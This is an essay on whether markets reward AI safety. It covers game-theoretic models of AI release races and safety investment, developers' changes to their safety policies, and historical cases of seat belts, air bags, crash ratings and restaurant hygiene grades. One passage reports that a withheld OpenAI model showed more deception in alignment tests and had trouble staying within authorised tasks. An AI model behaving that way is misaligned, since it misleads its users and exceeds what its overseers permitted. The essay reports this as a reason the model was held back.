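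Whether the firms race depends on the size of the first mover's advantage. If the first mover kept only 60% of the market, each firm would do better to wait, whatever the other did.

Whether firms race also depends on how similar their products are. If the two firms' flaws were unrelated, the chance that both products were safe would fall from 80% to 64%. A firm would then be less likely to face a rival in the second period, so a head start would be worth less. If the first mover again kept 80% of the market, a firm would earn $48 million if both waited and $47.2 million if it released first, so it would wait if it expected its rival to wait. If it expected its rival to release, it would release too, earning $38 million instead of $28.8 million. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. A credible promise to wait could prevent this race, but not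 the one in the table, where each firm would gain by breaking its promise.

Competition can also make firms too slow to release. Suppose again that the two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 25% chance of being unsafe, that tests catch only 70% of unsafe products, and that the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market. A firm that waits while its rival releases learns whether its own product is safe without releasing it.

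| | Rival waits | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | $5.6 million | $30 million |
| Firm releases at once | −$5 million | $12.5 million |

Now each firm prefers to wait whatever the other does, and together they earn about $11 million instead of the $25 million they could have earned by both releasing immediately. Waiting does not protect the public very well, because if the product is unsafe, there is still a 51% chance that at least one firm's test misses the danger and that firm releases it later. If the product is safe, customers lose a period of use while the firms wait. On these figures, society would be $55 million better off with an early release.

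This argument for early release assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and stop the harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but not for a model that has already helped someone make a weapon, or for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a firm gains nothing from what it learns after release if it cannot withdraw the product. They also show that if the possible harm is large enough, and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first, society is best served when neither firm releases early.

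In the general analysis, which sets liability equal to profit, the effect of competition depends on how likely the product is to be unsafe. At low risk there is a danger of a race, and at higher risk there is a danger of too little early release. Above a risk of about 73%, neither firm releases early, so competition makes no difference. More accurate tests don't always help, because they make waiting more valuable, and an early release that was sensible with poor tests can then become premature.

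Choi and colleagues recommend reducing the first mover's advantage and the similarity of AI systems, for example by supporting open-weight models and giving academic researchers more computing power. Open-weight models are an awkward remedy because developers cannot recall them, and companies that build on the same one will share its flaws. Choi and colleagues favour direct regulation of risky releases where such measures are not enough. They also say their model leaves out how much firms invest in safety, which is the subject of the other paper.

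### How much to spend

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing deployers. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes causes accidents, such as giving a customer wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency then faces fines or a damaged reputation.

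The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training. It then bargains with each deployer over the fee. After that, each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally how much to sell. A deployer's cost per unit of sales is

cost = a + b / N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the extra cost of accidents when N is 1. The exponent β says how quickly accidents fall as data grow. If it is 1, doubling the data halves the cost of accidents. The provider's data count towards N for every deployer, but for less than the deployer's own data, which suit its tasks better.

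Each deployer has a target for N and collects whatever the provider has not supplied. The target is

N = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of a unit of data and A is the profit that the deployer gains when its cost per unit falls by one. To find the target that would be best for the industry's total profit, or for society, one replaces A with the gain to the industry or to society. These gains depend on the number of deployers, m, and on how substitutable their products are, γ, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones.

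The table covers a case with three deployers, a substitutability of 0.5, an exponent of 1 and the provider's investment held fixed. It omits a factor common to all three gains.

| Whose gain counts | Gain from lower cost | With m = 3 and γ = 0.5 | Target, if the industry's is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The industry as a whole | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| The deployer alone | 2(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) | 3.33 | 129 |
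| Industry and customers ("market welfare") | 3 + γ(m − 1) | 4 | 141 |

The deployers aim for 29% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the deployer but only a transfer within the industry. The deployers' target is still about 9% below the level that maximises market welfare, because some of the benefit of lower costs goes to customers.

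Stronger competition can also raise deployers' targets above the welfare level. This happens when γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2, which requires at least eight deployers (m) if substitutability (γ) is 0.5. But each of the eight has a smaller share of the market, and so gains less from cutting its costs. If the size of the market stays the same, the target with eight deployers is about 1% above the welfare level but 23% lower than the target with three. In Tsoy's model, competition can therefore make firms invest more than is efficient while leaving each product less safe than it would be in a more concentrated market.

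The provider has weaker incentives to invest in safety. In the main version of the model, it pays nothing for accidents and gains from safety only because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model. It negotiates that fee after it has spent the money, and it receives only part of each deployer's gain. Suppose it gets half of the gain through a subscription fee, and the square root of its data counts towards N. As long as the deployers are adding data of their own, the provider invests a quarter of the amount that would maximize the industry's profit. The deployers would be better off if they jointly paid it to invest more, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment.

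The deployers fill the gap up to their own target, so the products aren't necessarily less safe. The only result may be wasted effort, as when three deployers each collect data that the provider could have collected once for all of them. Safety suffers when the provider should have gone beyond the deployers' target and did not.

Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers, which is closer to the competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In this model, competition lowers fees but doesn't change investment in safety. This conclusion should carry little weight, because the simplest version assigns deployers to providers at random before anyone invests, so no provider can win a customer by being safer. It also assumes that switching is costly, since otherwise providers would cut their prices until they earned nothing.

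The figures of 29% and 9% cover only smaller errors that become less frequent with more data, because Tsoy excludes catastrophes. The main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the 9% is not an estimate of how far safety falls short of what the public needs. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that it could raise or lower the best level of investment. Safer products cost less to supply, so firms sell more of them, and if some accidents are unavoidable, higher sales mean more of those. Deployers in the model care about safety because accidents cost them money. If customers and courts penalize them only lightly, b is small. With an exponent of 1, cutting b to a quarter of its value halves the deployers' target.

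Other models suggest that rules and public scrutiny can backfire, whether firms compete or cooperate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one provider and one deployer. It finds that a weak minimum standard for the deployer alone could make the final product less safe than no standard at all, because the provider could leave more of the safety work to the deployer. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard either raises investment or leaves it unchanged, though a very strict one could lead deployers to give up the technology. Whether weak regulation backfires therefore depends on market details that neither paper measures.

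*Safety versus performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) compares developers of different sizes. An established company risks its reputation if its model behaves badly, so it has to give up some performance for safety. A newcomer attracts less scrutiny and can concentrate on performance, which lets it enter the market with much less data than the established company has. This makes the market more competitive, but reputational pressure on well-known developers can then help less careful ones catch up.

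### What developers have done

Anthropic's change to its pause commitment is the clearest case of a developer citing its rivals when changing its safety rules. In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

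On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a new version. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", a term Askell and colleagues had also used. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

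Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, and this promise lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor introduces a better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

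These promises do not cover a close race against careless rivals, the situation in which Choi and colleagues' model predicts premature release. They apply when Anthropic would lose relatively little by waiting, because nobody is close behind or because everyone else is being careful too. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* narrows this gap slightly. It says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases as well, but this commits Anthropic only to considering a pause.

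In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might find the strictest protections impossible to achieve. The company gave the press a simpler explanation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

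A company has reason to blame its rivals for a decision that also suits its shareholders. A week before the change, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, quoted Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year. Fear of falling behind and the wish to grow would lead to the same policy, so we can't tell from this episode how much each contributed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. If so, the change also damaged the trust that Askell and colleagues considered important for cooperation, because rivals have less reason to rely on a promise that the company can rewrite.

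Competition also helped safety frameworks spread. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, though most risk management remained voluntary. Publishing a framework costs little. Anthropic says that the protections it has put in place so far also came at a reasonable cost, but that the next ones may not. These examples are consistent with developers copying each other's safety measures while those are cheap, but they offer little evidence on whether developers would copy expensive ones.

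Law can change this calculation because it applies to rivals as well. SB 53, a California law, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's transparency hub distinguishes the framework the company wrote to comply with this law from its voluntary policy. The law does not require a pause, but a developer that complies with it knows that its competitors in California are bound by it too.

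OpenAI made its rules depend on its rivals ten months before Anthropic did. Its *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would remain more protective than the other developer. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competitive pressure on its safeguards and wanted to be free to respond, but it is not evidence that the company has lowered them. If several developers have rules like this, however, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their requirements.

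Even fierce competition does not always override a failed safety test. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model reportedly showed more deception and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks. However, these faults would mainly have hurt the model's buyers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back, and the case is weak evidence about dangers that fall only on outsiders. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

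A decision by the Chinese developer Moonshot is better evidence about harm to outsiders, in this case the victims of hackers. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, published by The Next Web in October 2026, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot later made the model available to download, after which it could no longer monitor how people used it, so a protection built in during training was more useful than one that relied on monitoring.

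Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement over its previous model, which had scored 33%, and still released a far more capable hacking tool. It also kept its place in the market. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) still ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models in early December. The case suggests that a developer will give up some capability to protect outsiders when it can keep its lead, but not that it would do so if this let a rival overtake it.

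Anthropic gave up more when it held back its Mythos model against its customers' wishes. It still gave access to launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers did. In June 2026, about two months after announcing the restriction, it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. A developer that far ahead can wait two months without losing the first mover's advantage, but one whose rival is about to release a similar model cannot count on doing so.

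## Has safety sold when buyers were told about it?

An AI developer would have less to fear from a hasty rival if customers chose the safer product. Ford advertised the safety of its cars in the 1956 model year, and Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history for the US Department of Transportation, went back to the figures and concluded that safety had sold rather well. American carmakers long believed that "safety doesn't sell", and their proof was that Ford fell behind Chevrolet that year and dropped the subject within months. A museum's page on one of the advertisements, The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, gives the usual account, that selling safety did not mean selling more cars.

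### Ford's safety campaign

Nash, a smaller carmaker, had tried first, installing seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949. When it checked a year later, people had used the belts in only 1,000 of them. George Romney, who ran Nash's successor company, told Congress in 1957 that customers had asked dealers to take the belts out.

Many of these customers misjudged what belts did. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022), they thought belts were uncomfortable and unsafe, and that it was better to be thrown from a crashing car than to stay inside. They also feared that a belt would trap them if the car caught fire or sank. Cornell University researchers who studied real accidents found that ejection more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. In accidents that injured someone, only 0.2% of the vehicles caught fire, and only 0.3% of the accidents involved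 water. No carmaker had yet paid for a serious campaign to correct these beliefs, so we can learn little from Nash's experience about what informed buyers wanted.

Ford advertised the safety of its 1956 cars. Its engineers had compared 81 cars with seat belts against 81 similar cars without them in similar accidents, and found belts reduced injuries by about 60%. Every 1956 Ford came with stronger door latches, a steering wheel that absorbed some of the impact and a mirror less likely to scatter glass. Buyers could add padding for the dashboard and sun visors for $16, or the padding and seat belts for $25. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, believed in the cause, but he also had little else to advertise, because Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its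 own.

The company later compared the first-year demand for its safety options with that for earlier novelties.

| Option | First year on sale | Share of Ford buyers who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | about 14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

These figures come from a Ford press release arguing that the public would buy safety, and Ford chose the comparisons. Ford said one buyer in seven ordered belts, while Ronan also cites a count of 11.2% of cars. Either figure may understate demand, because dealers ran short of belts. McNamara testified that Ford had suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying 50 a month. But the padding and belts were cheap because Ford supplied them at cost, so the orders show that many people would pay what safety cost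 to provide, not that Ford could have profited from it. Even at that price, more than half of buyers declined the padding and at least 85% did without belts.

It is harder to tell whether the campaign sold cars. Ronan reports that industry sales fell by 26.6% from 1955 to 1956, but the numbers of cars he gives elsewhere imply a fall of about 15%. His table of new-car registrations is a better guide. It shows Ford's market share rising from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, when Ford had little new styling to offer, while General Motors (GM), which owned Chevrolet, stayed at 50.8%. This does not prove that safety helped, since Chrysler was losing customers and some of them would have gone to Ford anyway. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety drove buyers away. Safety was hardly the best sales pitch available either, since Ford's share rose again in 1957, to 30.4%, after the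 company had gone back to advertising style and performance.

GM began to pull ahead of Ford in late December 1955, and by late January Ford's managers had told the publicity department to play down safety, without waiting for the full year's figures. New advertisements without the theme appeared in March. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader later wrote that GM had put pressure on Ford. By his account, one GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales to complain, and others appealed to former GM men in Ford's management. Ronan reports this pressure as one possible explanation for Ford's change but has no independent evidence for it.

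For the few months it lasted, the advertising campaign made rivals compete on safety. GM had said earlier that it would not provide seat belts, but by late autumn 1955 it had decided to sell them as an option.

Buyers had no easy way to know whether a seat belt would work. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, which tests products for its members, bought 39 brands and tested them using methods devised by a Cornell laboratory, and 26 failed. Buckles broke, stitching tore and anchorages gave way. The failures included belts offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

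A seat belt's strength is close to a pure credence property, because drivers could wear a weak belt for years and discover the fault only in a crash. A maker of sound belts could not easily prove that its product was better than one that looked the same, and the industry was slow to help. The carmakers' trade association, whose dominant member was GM, opposed a plan for the American Standards Association to write a standard. Engineers published their own recommendations in November 1955, too late for many of the belts already on sale.

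### Fear of the whole product

GM claimed that nobody wanted belts, but it also feared that any talk of crashes in advertisements would make people think of driving as dangerous and put them off buying cars at all. These two objections to safety advertising are hard to reconcile, because an advertisement about safety could hardly have scared off buyers who did not care about it.

The fear made more commercial sense for GM than for Ford. If Ford's campaign had caused its whole gain in market share, from 27.6% to 28.4%, but had also cut total car sales by 2%, Ford would still have sold about 0.8% more cars than before. GM, with an unchanged share of a smaller market, would have sold 2% fewer. Ford's sales would have fallen only if total sales had dropped by more than about 2.8%. A company that already has half the market gains less by taking customers from rivals and loses more when total sales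 fall, so one would expect the largest seller to be the most reluctant to advertise safety.

Airlines came to a similar view of their own advertising. In a Fortune article, *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) describes research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements. Any of these might make a reader think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this habit in the 1980s by stressing how secure it was in response to hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. According to Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, the disaster persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

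Gioino argues that AI companies, especially Anthropic, are now repeating the mistake. Dario Amodei often speaks about the dangers of AI and presents his company as the careful one, which implies that the industry is unsafe. Anthropic ran a television advertisement showing a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, said he took it for satire. Gioino links this approach to polls in which nearly half of American adults under 30 say that AI does more harm than good, and more than three-quarters of Americans say they trust it only rarely or sometimes.

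The polls only weakly support the argument. People have many other reasons to distrust AI, from wrong answers to the fear of losing their jobs, and none of these surveys isolates the effect of companies' warnings. Amodei blames the distrust on the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it promised, though he has an obvious interest in that explanation. Use of AI has also kept rising while trust has fallen, so even if warnings have frightened people, they have not yet stopped many from using it.

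Gioino also concedes that the safety message worked on engineers, investors and business buyers. This is a large concession because businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue. A message that reassures a bank's risk department may alarm a student, but a company that sells mainly to banks can accept that.

The comparison with airlines has another weakness. Airlines can leave safety out of their advertisements because passengers have other reasons to trust them. Governments license aircraft and pilots, and independent investigators publish the causes of crashes. Customers would have much less reason to trust an AI company that stopped mentioning danger.

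Pan Am's experience offers AI companies a different warning from GM's. In its advertisements, Pan Am promised something it could not fully control, and then it publicly failed to deliver it. An AI developer that builds its brand on safety takes the same risk.

### The law and the air bag

Ford's retreat left safety as an option that few carmakers promoted. Ten years later, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which set up a federal agency to write safety standards for cars. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, a history of the air bag, says the law came about largely because carmakers seemed to pay too little attention to safety. Seat belts were among the first things the agency required, but as late as 1980 only about 11% of Americans wore them.

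Safety researchers turned to air bags because they work without the driver's cooperation. GM built about 10,000 cars with air bags for the 1974 to 1976 model years, then stopped, saying demand was too low. Its officials later acknowledged that the company had done little to promote them. Up to this point, the case resembles the one from 1956.

In 1984 the government ruled that new cars would gradually have to come with automatic restraints, either air bags or belts that fastened themselves. Buyers much preferred air bags, and by 1992 more than half of new cars had at least one. *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) attributes this growth to customers' willingness to pay for air bags, and finds that they would pay more as they heard from friends and the media how air bags had performed in real crashes.

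One such story came from Virginia in March 1990, when two Chrysler LeBarons collided on a blind hilltop at a closing speed of 70 miles an hour. According to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, it was the first recorded collision between two cars in which an air bag protected each driver. Both drivers walked away with minor injuries, although one was not wearing a seat belt. Buyers could learn from such stories that air bags worked in real crashes, which a carmaker's advertisement could not prove.

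The law deserves more credit for the spread of air bags than Mannering and Winston give it when they conclude that the market generally worked efficiently. From the late 1980s American carmakers had to install an automatic restraint, and the main alternative to an air bag was an automatic belt that many drivers disliked. Mercatus Center's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1998) also discusses the spread of air bags in the context of the 1984 rule and the preference for them over automatic belts. Buyers' choices in those years show that they would pay for an air bag rather than take an automatic belt, but not that carmakers would have offered air bags so widely if the law had not required an automatic restraint.

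Better evidence for the market comes from abroad. Albaum reports that air bags spread quickly in Canada, Australia and much of Europe because customers there had heard of the good results in America. He had been an officer of an insurance company that supported air-bag rules, and he does not claim to be neutral. But this finding runs against the case for regulation, so his bias makes it more believable. It seems that American law put air bags in enough cars for people to learn what they did, and buyers in other countries then asked for them.

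Buyers may be willing to pay for a safety device even if it doesn't save lives. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, used data on individual drivers to study air bags and antilock brakes. They found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely than others to acquire these devices, but that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They think drivers probably used the extra protection to travel faster. If so, the devices were worth their price to buyers even though they did little to reduce accidents.

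### Crash-test ratings

Buyers can easily compare air bags, because a car either has them or does not, but it is harder to compare how well the rest of the car protects its occupants. The US government's road safety agency began publishing crash-test results in 1979 and now rates cars with up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by insurers, runs its own tests and names the best performers Top Safety Picks.

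A car that wins such an award may sell well because it is better in other ways, so the effect of the award on sales is difficult to isolate. In *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, Duong and Scott (2025) addressed this problem by comparing sales while holding individual test results constant, using Texas vehicle registrations from 2014 to 2019. They could do this because IIHS changes the requirements for its award most years, so two cars with the same results could receive different awards in different years. In 2017, for example, one of the eight tests did not count towards the award, but in 2018 a car needed at least an "acceptable" result in that test.

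They found that the award raised demand for a model by about 11%. An average model had 0.6% of the market, so the award was worth roughly another 0.07 percentage points. When they applied the requirements of earlier years to the same cars, they found no comparable effect, which suggests that buyers were responding to the award itself. The 11% includes the effect of advertising, since carmakers and dealers publicise awards. The result still applies to a company deciding whether safety pays, because the company would advertise its award too.

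Ratings also let us test GM's old fear. In 2013 IIHS published results from a new, harder frontal crash test of small SUVs. The Subaru Forester did well and the Jeep Patriot did badly. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* reports a survey of dealers about the weeks before and after the announcement. Forester sales rose 14% and total Subaru sales rose 11%. Patriot sales fell 2%, while total Jeep sales rose 1%. Among Subaru dealers, 77% said customers had mentioned the maker's performance in recent crash tests, compared with 12% of Jeep dealers.

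There is no sign here that bad news about one vehicle frightened people away from the others, and little sign that it hurt the Patriot. Perhaps the people who had read the results went straight to Subaru, and those who walked into a Jeep showroom had never seen them. The evidence covers only two weeks and relies on what dealers chose to report, and IIHS has an interest in showing that its tests matter. In IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, its president responded to the results by saying "Safety sells". Still, dealers could hardly have missed a large, sudden drop in sales across the category.

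Ratings affect the design of cars as well as their sales, though not always in the best way. IIHS says its ratings have prompted carmakers to make improvements because they know customers are paying attention. *A Market Systems Analysis of the U.S. Sport Utility Vehicle Market* points out that carmakers have an incentive to design for the particular test that determines the stars on the window sticker. The government runs its frontal test at 35 miles an hour, but about 98% of frontal crashes in the United States happen at lower speeds. A car designed to do well in that test may protect its occupants less well in milder, more common crashes. An earlier simulation suggested that a slower test could reduce serious injuries.

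How an agency presents its results also matters. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, note that most vehicles earn four or five stars from the government and that ratings below three are rare. In one part of the IIHS side-impact test, engineers precisely measure how close the pillar between the doors ends up to the middle of the driver's seat. The institute converts that distance into one of four grades, so a car that barely earns "good" looks the same as one that earns it easily.

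Liu and colleagues combined crash-test measurements with records of deaths to build a continuous rating, then simulated what people would have bought if they had seen it. In the simulation, buyers chose different cars and deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States. The simulation is based on how buyers responded to the existing grades, and they might respond less to a decimal than to stars. It also assumes that carmakers wouldn't change their cars. With a continuous rating, carmakers could earn credit for every improvement, but without a next grade to reach, some might do less than they do now. Liu and colleagues judge that this reduction would have to be large to cancel the benefit.

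Under the present system, a carmaker whose car already earns the top grade has a reason to improve its result only because the requirements for that grade keep rising. IIHS has generally made its award harder to win over time and has added new tests. If an agency never did this, nearly every car would soon earn its top grade, and buyers would learn little from its ratings.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

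Restaurants in Los Angeles are a clearer test, because county inspectors had scored their hygiene for years before customers could see the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their results. From January 1998 inspectors issued a card for the window, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants below 70 got a card showing the score itself.

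Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results with the sales-tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants not yet visited could serve as a comparison group for those that already had a card. Cities within the county also made displaying the card compulsory on different dates, and until then restaurants could choose whether to display it.

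Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised an A-grade restaurant's revenue by 5.7%, or nearly $15,000 a year for the average restaurant. They raised a B-grade restaurant's revenue by 0.7% and lowered a C-grade restaurant's by 1%. Where display was voluntary, an A raised revenue by 3.3%.

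These figures are also evidence against the fear that talking about danger drives customers away. Diners had just seen film of filthy kitchens, and the county was putting grade cards in every restaurant window that reminded them of it, yet A-grade restaurants gained far more than C-grade ones lost. A-grade restaurants may have taken some of that business from restaurants still waiting for a card, so the gain does not prove that people ate out more.

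Restaurants seemed to respond by cleaning up. After adjusting for two changes in the scoring rules, Jin and Leslie found that average scores rose by 5.3% under compulsory display and 3.9% under voluntary display. The small difference may support Milgrom's argument that good sellers will disclose by choice and force the rest to follow, or restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected display to become compulsory soon. Jin and Leslie don't treat the result as strong evidence either way.

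Higher scores might also mean that inspectors had become more generous, knowing that a low grade would now cost an owner money. To check this, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for illnesses usually caught from food, which fell by about 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions from New York to South Korea adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared, and in 61% of the policy debates that later researchers found, someone cited the fall in illness. Campaigners use similar figures, such as the 13.1% drop cited in CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a guide that encourages cities to introduce grades.

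The result did not hold up under closer study. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009 in place of the original five years, along with reports of illness that doctors and laboratories must file by law. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. The outbreak was already fading when Los Angeles County began grading restaurants. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County and in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

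| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the first year of grading, cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and about 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades on Los Angeles's timetable. It estimated that compulsory grades had cut hospital admissions by about 24%, though these counties had no such grades. The same calculation for Los Angeles gave about 27%. Once they corrected the method, the effect of Los Angeles's grades disappeared.

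In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. The fall they reported was pronounced relative to central and northern California but insignificant relative to the rest of southern California. The southern comparison matters most because the outbreak happened in the south, and the two sides largely agree on its result.

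Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, and they say they have no evidence against them. So diners probably did reward clean restaurants once they could identify them. But the claim that kitchens became cleaner has lost its support, because the hospital figures were the main reason to think the higher scores reflected real improvement. Grades could have moved customers towards restaurants that scored well on inspections without making anyone less likely to fall ill.

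A later experiment in San Francisco also found that diners react to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp began to show the city's scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. Yelp pages for the lowest-scoring restaurants also carried a prominent alert, which only made the same scores easier to notice, and this reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to receive a second one.

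### Indifferent, or unable to compare?

The restaurant revenues are the clearest evidence that buyers had been unable to compare products on safety. If diners had not cared about hygiene, a card in the window would not have changed where they ate. Texan car buyers also responded to an award when the test results behind it were the same. In both cases, people had seemed indifferent only because they could not tell which product was safer.

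Ignorance explains only part of the weak demand for safety. Ford's customers had heard a great deal about belts and could buy them at cost, yet most didn't. Some still held the old mistaken beliefs, and others thought belts were too much trouble. Even where good information works best, its effects are moderate. An 11% rise in demand is valuable to a carmaker, but a new body style might raise demand as much.

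Surveys of car buyers suggest why. In one that IIHS cites, 86% of drivers called safety a very important consideration. But the National Academies, which advise the US government, found that people tend to settle first on a type of vehicle they want and can afford, and only then use safety to narrow down the models.

A rating can therefore turn safety from a baseline expectation into a performance quality, at least for a while. Buyers assume that every car on sale is safe enough until someone shows them that one is safer, and then they reward that car until its rivals catch up. A seller's own advertisements are a poor substitute for a rating, because a company can praise a bad seat belt as easily as a good one. An AI company that wants credit for its safety also needs an evaluator that buyers trust.

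Even a perfect rating would give buyers little reason to protect outsiders. A heavy car protects its occupants but endangers people outside it. Duong and Scott estimate that adding 1,000 pounds to a car raises the risk of a death in the car it hits by about 31% of the average risk. Crash-test ratings don't account for weight, because the frontal tests simulate a collision between two cars of equal weight. If the ratings did, they would describe a buyer's own risk more accurately, and buyers would choose heavier cars. Each 100 pounds added to the average car on the road would lead buyers to choose cars another 7 pounds heavier. Duong and Scott put the immediate cost in other people's lives at up to $215 million.

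Customers would probably favor a chatbot with a good grade for accuracy, as diners favored restaurants with an A, but a good grade for refusing to help hackers might attract few customers.

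## How hard do customers and investors punish a public safety failure?

Most products carry no safety rating, so buyers usually learn that a product is unsafe when it fails in public. If buyers take safety for granted until then, a seller's main market incentive to prevent a failure is the business it would lose afterward. Researchers have measured this loss after failures involving cars, aircraft, toys and stolen data, most often from the seller's share price.

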